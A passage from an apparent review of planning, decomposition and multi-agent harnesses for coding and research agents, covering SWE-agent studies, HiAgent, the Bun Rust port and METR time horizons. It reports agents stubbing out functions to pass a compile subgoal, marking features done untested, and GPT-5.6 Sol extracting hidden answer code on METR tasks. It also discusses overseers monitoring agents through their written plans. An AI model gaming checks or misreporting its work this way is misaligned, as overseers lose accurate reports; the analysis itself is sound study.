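
The plan influences the agents. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with one that omitted this step. They may have taken the omission as a sign to skip it, which would also help explain why Liu and colleagues found an incomplete plan more harmful than none.

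But the models also have habits from training. Devstral-small follows much the same workflow with or without a plan, and it still reproduced bugs before patching them when the plan put patching first. The order score can't be used to measure how far agents departed from that plan, because the study's labelling rules never count a test written after an edit as reproduction. An agent that followed the reordered plan exactly would still score at most 0.75 for order.

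Each model also solved 11 to 34 issues without a plan that it had failed to solve with one. Some of this was chance, and only 4 to 16 per model remained when Liu and colleagues counted only the issues with consistent results. In these, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues point out that the model may have remembered the patch from training.

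The reminders raised the success rate for all four models, but they raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three may have improved because the reminders kept them out of unrelated parts of the code. That would change how well they carried out a phase but not whether they reached it, so the compliance score would not reflect it.

### Whether compliance predicts success

If following the plan helps, runs that solved their issue should have higher compliance scores than runs that didn't. The table shows which of these two groups complied more under the standard plan, and the average scores when the harness repeated the plan. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated.

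| Model | More compliant under the standard plan | p-value | Score with reminders, solved | Score with reminders, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Solved runs | 0.00001 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Solved runs | 0.032 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Solved runs | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | Unsolved runs | 0.285 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The large gap for DeepSeek-R1 probably reflects its faulty commands, since a run that breaks down early covers few phases and doesn't solve the issue. For the other three models, compliance differs by at most 0.05 between solved and unsolved runs in every variation that has a plan. GPT-5 mini tends to follow the plan more closely on hard issues, and it also fails those issues more often. Compliance is therefore a weak predictor of success, and the claim in *From Plan to Action* that following the plan helps all agents is too strong.

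Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that is less likely to have appeared in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and agents often kept reading and editing without reaching validation. This fits the idea that some compliance on the older set comes from familiarity. However, the comparison uses only 31 issues, and at least one model had solved each of them under the standard plan, so the selection favours that plan over the variations.

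### Plans that the models wrote themselves

SWE-agent's plan comes from its developers, so it can't show whether a model does what it has said it will do. Oota and colleagues had models write their own plans for software issues, household tasks and websites. The model first chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list, a list that it revises after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a search through several alternative plans. They compared three arrangements:

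- The agent uses ReAct, choosing one action at a time without a separate plan.
- The agent uses ReAct with its own plan in the prompt.
- Separate software for each kind of plan controls what the model does next.

In the second arrangement, a program checked whether the agent had kept to its plan. It allowed extra actions, but every step it could check had to appear in the planned order. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows whichever kind of plan worked best for each model when the software applied it to every issue.

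| Model | Plans kept | Solved without a plan | Solved with own plan in prompt | Solved with the best kind of plan under software control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

The agents followed 21.5% to 27.4% of their plans on household tasks in ALFWorld, and 28.2% to 67.9% on two sets of web tasks. They followed longer plans less often. On the software issues, they followed 13% to 26% of plans with four or five steps, but 4% to 16% of those with six or seven.

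These rates look much worse than the compliance scores in the SWE-agent study because the test is stricter: a plan fails if even one step is missing. DeepSeek's software plans averaged 4.6 steps. At that length, an agent with an independent 74% chance of carrying out each step would follow most of the steps but complete only about 25% of its plans in full.

The check is also unreliable. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71 (Cohen's kappa of 0.35). The program agreed with each person slightly less, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The rates are rough estimates, but the decline with length is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

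Putting the plan in the prompt improved results on software issues only for Qwen. All three models did better under software control, but not necessarily because they completed the plan. The hierarchy of subgoals was the best kind of plan for all three, yet in one set of runs DeepSeek completed an average of only 2.0 of its 13.7 planned units, and Qwen 2.4 of 9.4. The software may have helped by restarting the model on smaller pieces of work or by giving it more chances to succeed. Running plain ReAct three times and having a model select one result solved 41.0% of issues with DeepSeek and 30.4% with Qwen, close to their scores with the hierarchy.

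The case for software control is stronger on household tasks. DeepSeek completed 48.0% of them with its plan in the prompt and 91.8% with software that tried several alternative plans. Three runs of plain ReAct with a judge reached 52.6%. However, when the models chose which kind of plan to use, their choices worked no better than the same mix of plans assigned without regard to the task.

### A plan from a stronger model

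If a model's own plan adds little, a plan from a better planner might add more. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. They ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and varied only the source of the plan.

| Source of the plan | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
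| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

One percentage point equals five issues, so the gap between the two Qwen planners means little. Sonnet's plans added 15 points, or 75 issues, which is too many to dismiss as chance. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this gain entirely to the quality of the plan.

But the stronger model may have diagnosed the problem as well as dividing the work into steps. Suppose a program reads some dates in the wrong time zone. One plan might list only the steps of finding the code that reads dates, reproducing the error, correcting it and running the tests. Another might identify a particular function that drops the time zone when a date ends in "Z" and include the fix, which is to pass the time zone on. The agent carrying out that second plan would have little left to do except write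 the change.

Sonnet had ample opportunity to write the second kind of plan. The planner could explore the code, but not change it, for up to 500 turns before the executor's 100 turns began. GLM-4.7, another model that the researchers later used to collect training examples, spent about 25 turns per issue on planning. Writing an eight-step outline doesn't take 25 turns, so it probably spent most of them investigating the bug. Other software planners also identify where to make changes. Thangarajah and colleagues cite HULA, an Atlassian system whose planner identified 86% of the files that needed changing on SWE-bench.

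*DCAS* doesn't include any of the plans or score their contents, so it can't show whether they helped by giving the location and cause of the bug or by breaking the work into steps. Sonnet may also have remembered some of the published fixes and passed them on. A better test would give the executor only the location and cause of the bug, or only the steps with those details removed. Without such a test, the 15 points measure the overall benefit of a stronger model's help, and we don't know how much of it comes from decomposition.

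The gain from Qwen's own plan was 5.4 points in Claude Code, 1.4 in the OpenCode harness and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness with no planning phase. None of this gain can come from another model's knowledge, but some of it comes from extra time to read the code.

Training may also reduce the need for a written plan. Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen on the planning phases of 576 successful GLM-4.7 runs, and it then solved 53.8% of issues without a plan and 53.2% with its own. When the training also covered execution, it solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one. Qwen probably learned a useful way to investigate bugs that it could apply without first writing down the steps. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have benefited simply from training on successful runs.

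### Plans with and without feedback

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (Chong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a plan depends on the information used to make it. The agent rewrites a CUDA kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) over several generations, trying to make it faster while keeping it correct.

Early changes affect every later version, so two complete runs can drift apart for reasons that have nothing to do with planning. The researchers avoided this by saving the programs from one run and giving the same saved programs to four models under four conditions:

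| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate plan** | The model rewrites the code directly | The model rewrites the code using reports from the tools |
| **Separate plan** | The model writes a plan, then the code | The model writes a plan based on the reports, then the code |

The reports came from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. The model had five attempts at each program and succeeded if at least one attempt worked.

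The paper reports the average effect of planning, φ, and the interaction between planning and feedback, σ. If planning changes the success rate by a without feedback and by b with it, then φ = (a + b)/2 and σ = b − a, so a = φ − σ/2 and b = φ + σ/2. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in generation 2, φ was −0.013 and σ was 0.333, so a separate plan lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points without feedback and raised it by 15 with feedback.

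The next table averages these effects over the first five generations, in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of a plan without feedback | Effect of a plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.4 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −8.8 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −4.9 | +18.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +10.5 | +6.6 |

With feedback, planning helped all four models on average. Without feedback, it hurt three of them but helped Qwen3-235B. Over all eight generations, planning without feedback still helped Qwen3-235B (+6.5 points) and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1 (+0.6). Chong and colleagues' figures vary too much between models and generations to support their claim that planning without feedback consistently makes performance worse.

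Two further tests examined what the models gained from the plans. One replaced the plan with a fixed text of the same length and format, which contained general advice but nothing about the program. This mainly hurt the weaker models, so the stronger ones apparently got little from the plan's content. The other gave the planner feedback about a different program from the same generation. Performance fell for every model, so a planner with wrong information can do more damage than one with no information.

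Plans from stronger models also helped weaker ones here, especially when both came from the same family. As in *DCAS*, the benefit may not come from decomposition. The replacement text copied the layout of a real plan, which began with "critical findings" about errors and slow code before listing steps. A planner needed feedback to fill in those findings with a diagnosis rather than a guess, which would explain why planning and feedback worked so well together.

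### Reading a plan to oversee an agent

Written plans might be valuable even if they improve performance only a little, because people can read them. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) about agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans as sentences and consult them when deciding what to do. An overseer can read those sentences to learn what the agent is trying to do, and can rewrite them to change its goals. A system trained only by reinforcement learning stores its goals, if it has any, in millions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

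The argument holds only if the sentences guide the agent's behaviour. The SWE-agent study partly supports this, since changing the plan changed what the agents did, but some of their behaviour came from habits that the plan didn't mention. Someone who read the reordered plan would have wrongly expected Devstral-small to edit the code before reproducing the bug.

Self-written plans provide a more direct test because they state what the model itself intended to do. On software issues, agents followed at most about a quarter of them. Many departures are harmless or even sensible, but some are failures. In one household run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its plan covered finding the tomato either in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, as a reader of the plan would expect. After heating the tomato,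 however, it kept opening, closing and examining the microwave and never went to the garbage can in 20 recorded actions, a failure the plan gave no sign of.

An overseer could compare the agent's actions with its plan as it works and step in when they differ. With a check as strict as the one Oota and colleagues used, DeepSeek would have triggered an alarm on about three quarters of software issues, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A looser check would miss more deviations. Using human judges doesn't solve the problem, since the two people who compared plans with actions disagreed on 29 of 100 runs.

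Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparative claim still holds in a weaker form, because a plan that partly predicts an agent's behaviour gives an overseer more information than no plan. Plans of three steps or fewer were also more reliable than long ones. Software that controls the order of the steps can make a plan more informative, because the agent can't quietly change the order. But the software doesn't control what happens within a step. A step described as "Patch the bug" could be a correct repair, a mistaken one or a deliberate security hole, so a reviewer still has to read the code.

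## Passing work and memory between steps in long software projects

Most issues in SWE-bench Verified take a person an hour or less to fix, so an agent can often finish one in a single session. But a project that runs for days soon produces more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once. Subgoals help by marking points where a system can drop the details of finished work and keep only the result.

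Suppose a task takes 60 steps and each step adds 500 tokens to the record. If the prompt contains the whole record, the model reads 29,500 tokens of history before the last step and 885,000 over the whole run, because it rereads the record at every step. Now suppose the task has six subgoals of ten steps each, and a 100-token summary replaces the record of each subgoal when it ends. The model never reads more than 5,000 tokens of history at once, and it reads 150,000 in total. The reduction grows with the length of the task, but it helps only if the summaries keep what the later steps need.

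### Replacing finished subgoals with summaries

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works on one subgoal at a time. At each step, the model either writes the next action for its current subgoal or, if it judges that subgoal complete, writes a new subgoal. A second model call condenses the finished subgoal's actions and observations into a short summary, which also records whether the agent achieved the subgoal and replaces the details in the prompt. If the model needs those details later, for instance to find out why something failed, it can call a function that restores them.

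The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on five sets of text-based tasks with a limit of 30 steps. The table compares HiAgent with an agent that wrote no subgoals and kept its full history in the prompt.

| Tasks | Success with full history | Success with HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30% | 60% |
| Gripper (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% |
| Tyreworld (changing a flat tyre) | 10% | 60% |
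| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 10% | 30% |
| Jericho (text adventure games) | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 21% | 42% |

The average success rate doubled, and the prompts were 35% shorter. Much of the gain came from Tyreworld. Without it, the average would have risen from about 24% to 38%.

Unlike the other agent, HiAgent writes subgoals and hides old details. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues tested a version on Tyreworld that wrote subgoals but kept the full history. It succeeded 40% of the time, so writing subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained on these tasks, and hiding old details accounts for the other 20. However, every success rate on Tyreworld is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the set has only about ten problems and that the 20-point gap may come from just two of them.

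Another version replaced the written summary with the agent's last observation before it finished the subgoal. It succeeded 30% of the time, less often than the version that kept everything. The difference may amount to a single problem, but it fits the idea that a long record can be better than a short one with the wrong contents.

Keeping the full history also seems to have made individual actions less reliable. In Blocksworld, after step 20, fewer than 10% of the full-history agent's actions could be carried out, compared with more than 80% of HiAgent's. The length of the history or the failed actions in it could have caused this, since models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. Part of the gap may also come from which runs lasted that long, because successful agents stop early while stuck ones continue until they reach the limit.

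### One handover in detail

HiAgent's tasks need at most 30 steps, so its summaries don't have to hold much information. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for longer everyday work, such as searching the web and writing a report from the results. The harness splits a request into at most six subgoals and works through them in order.

One request was to edit a slide presentation about the language of flowers. The user wanted the text revised using Wikipedia, a comparison of Eastern and Western meanings, a new photograph, one slide deleted and the conclusion updated. The planner wrote two subgoals, which were to collect the text and images and then to change the slides. The harness gives the second subgoal a compact record of the first:

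| Information from the research stage | What the editing stage receives |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The original |
| The findings | The answer that the research stage wrote |
| The image and other saved files | The files themselves |
| Searches that found nothing useful | Nothing |
| Reasons for preferring one source or image | Only what the answer mentions |

Leaving out the failed searches saves space and probably does no harm. Leaving out the reasons for a finding matters more, because a well-supported finding and a guess look the same at the editing stage unless the answer makes the difference clear.

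In this run, the editing stage failed with a file error, which the harness recorded. The harness's verifier detected that the presentation was missing and recommended applying the collected changes to the slides. A repair stage then produced the file, which passed verification. The research was still in the record, so the agent didn't have to repeat it.

A mistake in the research would be harder to catch than a missing file, because a claim is rewritten several times before it reaches a slide. If a web page is longer than 20,000 characters, a separate model summarises it first. The research stage reads that summary along with the start of the page and writes its own answer. Suppose the page explains that chrysanthemums are a sign of mourning in several European countries, and the summary shortens this to "in the West". The research stage repeats the shorter claim. The editing stage puts it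 on a slide and bases the new conclusion on a contrast between East and West. The verifier compares the presentation with the request and with the answers and files from each subgoal. The slides match the research answer, so it finds nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the verifier would have to open the original page.

This example is invented, but the verifier did accept a lot of imperfect work. Out of 104 tasks, 95 passed its check the first time, but only 58 received a perfect score from the benchmark's grader. So at least 37 of the results that the verifier accepted on the first check had faults, according to the grader, which was also a language model.

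Requirements are more likely to be lost the more times a model rewrites them. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and each summary has a 2% chance of dropping any one of them. If six sessions each summarise the previous summary, all 20 requirements survive with probability 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. If one session writes the list to a file and the others all read that file, the probability is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Passing on the user's own text avoids this loss if the model reads it properly. OneDayAgent keeps the original request throughout for this reason.

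### What decomposition added to OneDayAgent

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much decomposition and final verification add to the harness by running the same 104 tasks with them switched on or off. All runs used GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The score is the average share of the grader's points that the agent earned.

| Version | Score | Average time | Perfect scores | Scores of zero |
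|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.1% | 27.6 min | 52 | 9 |
| Decomposition only | 80.4% | 38.1 min | 54 | 3 |
| Verification only | 80.4% | 29.7 min | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 82.1% | 53.6 min | 58 | 5 |

Used alone, decomposition and verification each added 3.3 points, but verification took about two extra minutes per task and decomposition took more than ten. Adding decomposition to verification gained another 1.7 points and nearly doubled the time. That gain is equivalent to fewer than two complete tasks out of 104, and the results don't include a margin of error. Verification alone also beat the full system on 17 tasks.

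Even the first 3.3 points may not come entirely from splitting the work. The harness retries a failed subgoal up to twice, so turning on decomposition also gives the agent more attempts.

The test may underestimate the value of subgoals in longer projects. All four versions kept the software that compresses the record when it gets too long, because the agent could not finish tasks without it. In the full system, only 35 of the 104 tasks triggered this compression. Most tasks therefore fit within the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, which gave decomposition little chance to save memory.

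### Files and tests that outlast a session

Building a whole application fills many context windows, so each new session has to find out what the earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a design with two kinds of session. The first, called the initializer, sets up the project and turns the request into a list of features. Every later session makes some progress and leaves an updated record for the next. AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, lists what the initializer leaves behind for a request such as a copy of the chat program Slack:

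- a list of features, with a flag for each that records whether it passes its tests
- a progress file in ordinary language
- a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code
- a script that starts the application

A later session can trust some of these records more than others. The repository contains the actual code, and running the script shows at once whether the application still starts. The progress file is accurate only if the session that wrote it reported its work correctly. The flags can also be wrong, because a model decides when to set them. If a session marks "export to PDF" as passing because the button appears on the screen, the next session has no reason to check that the export works.

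A third-party summary of Anthropic's account, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three common failures. Agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. In some sessions, they tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code without notes. In some later sessions, they saw that much of the work was there and declared the whole project finished, much as SayCan often chose "done" too early. A feature list makes this last mistake less likely, because an agent starting a new session can count the features that don't pass yet.

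A later design from Anthropic uses three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator. The generator therefore no longer decides alone whether its code is good enough. According to InfoQ (2026), a run goes through 5 to 15 rounds of revision and sometimes takes up to four hours.

### Sub-agents that work at the same time

In the designs so far, one session starts when another ends. A harness can also run several sub-agents at once, which saves time but adds the problem of dividing the work between them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a detailed account of a system for answering research questions:

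1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its own context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes a subgoal for each sub-agent, usually three to five at a time.
3. The sub-agents search separately, each with its own context, and return their findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or finishes.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

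At first, the lead agent's subgoals were often too vague. When told to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The sub-agents couldn't see each other's work, so the two couldn't notice the overlap. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an answer format, suitable tools and sources, and the limits of its part. In early versions, the lead agent also sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so the developers added rules about how many to use.

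Sub-agents can save long results as files and give the lead agent only references to them, so that information isn't lost through repeated summaries. The lead agent still has to decide which files to open.

On an internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This question is easy to split up because each company's board can be looked up separately. The single agent searched the companies one by one and failed to find the answer.

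The 90.2% is a relative gain on a private test, and Anthropic gives neither of the two scores behind it. The multi-agent system also has a larger token budget. In Anthropic's data, such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent that made several complete attempts might close part of the gap, as repeated runs of plain ReAct did on software issues.

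Anthropic was cautious about using this design for programming. It wrote in June 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research tasks do, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other as they worked.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Less than a year later, one engineer used up to 64 agents at a time to rewrite a program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that Rust's compiler rejects or that Rust prevents by cleaning up automatically. Sumner started on 3 May 2026 and merged the new version 11 days later, when it passed all of Bun's tests on every platform.

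The agents ran in about 50 loops that Sumner set up in Claude Code. In the typical loop, one agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The table shows the main stages.

| Stage | Subgoal for one pass of the loop | How the system checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Decide how to express part of the Zig code in Rust | Reviewing agents, then Sumner |
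| Translation | Translate one of 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents |
| Compilation | Fix the errors in one *crate*, a unit that Rust compiles separately | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| First runs | Make one of Bun's commands work | The command itself and two reviewing agents |
| Testing | Fix one failing test | The test and two reviewing agents |

Two files carried decisions from the preparation to the later sessions. One gave Rust translations of common Zig patterns, and the other recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Without them, every agent would have had to make these choices again, and two agents might have chosen differently for files that share data.

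The original program mattered even more. For each file, an agent could read exactly what the new code had to do, down to the order of operations. The files also supplied the subgoals for the translation, so the work was much closer to carrying out a given plan than to designing a program.

The reviewing agents worked in separate contexts. In one example from Sumner, the reviewer saw only the changed code and was told to assume it was wrong. It found that the new code would free memory that another part of the program was still using, although the compiler had accepted the change. Losing information at the handover was useful here, because the reviewer didn't read the first agent's reasons for thinking the code was correct.

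### How the agents got in each other's way

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to undo each other's work. They shared one copy of the code, and one ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another ran the command that restores them, then one that permanently discards changes. Each command may have made sense to an agent that thought it had the code to itself. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the dangerous commands and divided the agents among four copies.

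Another problem came from the wording of a subgoal. When the agents were told to get all the crates to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. This achieved the subgoal as written but left the program less complete. Agents also began adding long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

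The division into crates also went wrong at first. Sumner wanted about 100 crates so that Rust could compile the program faster, but some depended on each other in a circle, which Rust doesn't allow. The plan had looked workable until the agents tried to fill in the details. Sumner ran one loop to decide where the code causing these circular dependencies belonged and another to move it. That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the 64 agents divided among themselves.

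### Existing tests and human supervision

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors about 12 hours. Most of the rewrite's 11 days therefore went into making the translated code run and pass its tests.

This was possible because Bun's tests already existed. They are written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed on at least one system, and two days later only 23 did. No agent deleted or skipped a test, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. A team starting a new program would have to write its tests first, and if agents wrote them, the tests could contain the same misunderstandings as the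 code.

Sumner also supervised the work closely. He spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, tried the process on three files before running it on all of them, and watched the loops for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He had also built the first version of Bun himself, partly by translating another program, so he knew which approach to choose. The models cost about $165,000 at public prices, which doesn't include the time of an engineer with his experience. The agents read roughly 113 tokens for every token they wrote, mostly text stored from earlier calls that the system could reread cheaply.

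The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, one of them because of a failed handover. Bun keeps a list of long file names, which grows in blocks. An agent that didn't yet have the right block size wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. The original value was 2,048 or a number calculated from the size of the list, so the maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed on some users' projects because they exceeded the new limit. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but it never became a subgoal for a later session, and all the tests passed with the temporary value.

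Sumner has fixed all 19 regressions, and he reports that the Rust version also fixes 128 older bugs. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, which confirms that the port shipped but doesn't show how reliable the new code is.

The rest of the account is Sumner's own, and he has an interest in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. Nobody can test his estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year. The account also covers a single project and was published after the project succeeded, so it can't show how often such attempts fail. Nobody ran the same port with one agent, or with the same agents and less supervision.

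### Which tasks split well

A task is easy to divide when each worker needs to know little about what the others are doing. Finding the board members of 100 companies meets this condition almost perfectly. The work on Bun's files met it fairly well once the two guides had settled the shared decisions, and the compiler could find many of the mismatches between the parts.

New software is harder to divide because the parts depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. Suppose one agent writes a timer that measures in milliseconds, and another writes the code that sets it, assuming seconds. They work in different files, so Git combines their changes without reporting a conflict, and the code compiles because both values are whole numbers. Each agent has completed its subgoal, but a delay meant to last 30 seconds lasts 30 milliseconds. A single agent that had just written the timer would probably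 remember the unit. Fu and colleagues list conflicts of meaning like this among the open problems for agents that share a program.

Dependence also limits how much time extra agents can save. If a share p of the work can be divided among w agents and the rest has to happen in order, the whole task runs at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/w)

times as fast. With 64 agents, that is about 39 times as fast when 99% of the work can be divided, 9 times when 90% can, and only twice when half can. The formula leaves out the time for writing subgoals, reading handovers and combining results, so the real gains are smaller. For work that mostly has to happen in order, one agent with good notes may be nearly as fast as a large group and much cheaper.

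The other condition is a way to check the combined result without relying on the agents' own reports. Bun's tests checked most of what the program does. The answer to a list question can be checked against public records, though someone has to do it. A slide presentation or research report has no such test, and a mistake in one part can affect the conclusion without making anything fail. More sub-agents would collect more material for such a report, but the lead agent would also have to accept more summaries without checking them.

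## How far reliable task length has grown, and what decomposition contributed

The Bun port suggests that agents can complete very long projects when an expert supervises them and good tests already exist. It gives little evidence of how long a task they can finish alone, or how often. METR measures this with time horizons, which express task length in hours of skilled human work. The longest horizon at 50% success rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in early 2026.

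### How METR turns task results into hours

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score all of them.

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
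2. METR tries the model on a small development set and chooses a harness for it. It then runs the model six times on every task in a separate test set.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for each task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

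Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. With h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the probability of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and shorter when the curve is flatter.

The contractors have about five years of experience on average, but they are new to the task. METR's two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

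METR also excludes work that is easy to divide. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, finding the board members of 100 companies, which Anthropic's sub-agents did well, would be a short task. A system could therefore become much better at dividing up such work without any change in its time horizon.

### From one hour to at least sixteen

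The table gives METR's estimates at 50% success. Some of them come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

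METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The last three rows suggest that growth did speed up, because the horizon rose from one hour to sixteen, or four doublings, in a little over a year.

The recent estimates are very rough, however. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR put GPT-5 at 2 h 17 min on its earlier suite and 3 h 34 min on the current one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so the suite has too few hard tasks to show where the best models start to fail.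 METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating has made the estimates less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated, and METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

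On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

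### Why 80% is the better guide, and still far from 99%

For anyone deciding what to delegate, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one. METR estimated the early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 h 06 min, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for the same model. The data also support the 80% figure better, because most of METR's tasks are shorter than eight hours.

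An 80% success rate means one task in five fails. If an agent is given five such tasks and the failures are independent, all five succeed only about a third of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and succeeded in some runs on the rest. More attempts would help only on that last group.

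### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one reliability level to another. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that the task contains. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives the reasoning, which is that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. It is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

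p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

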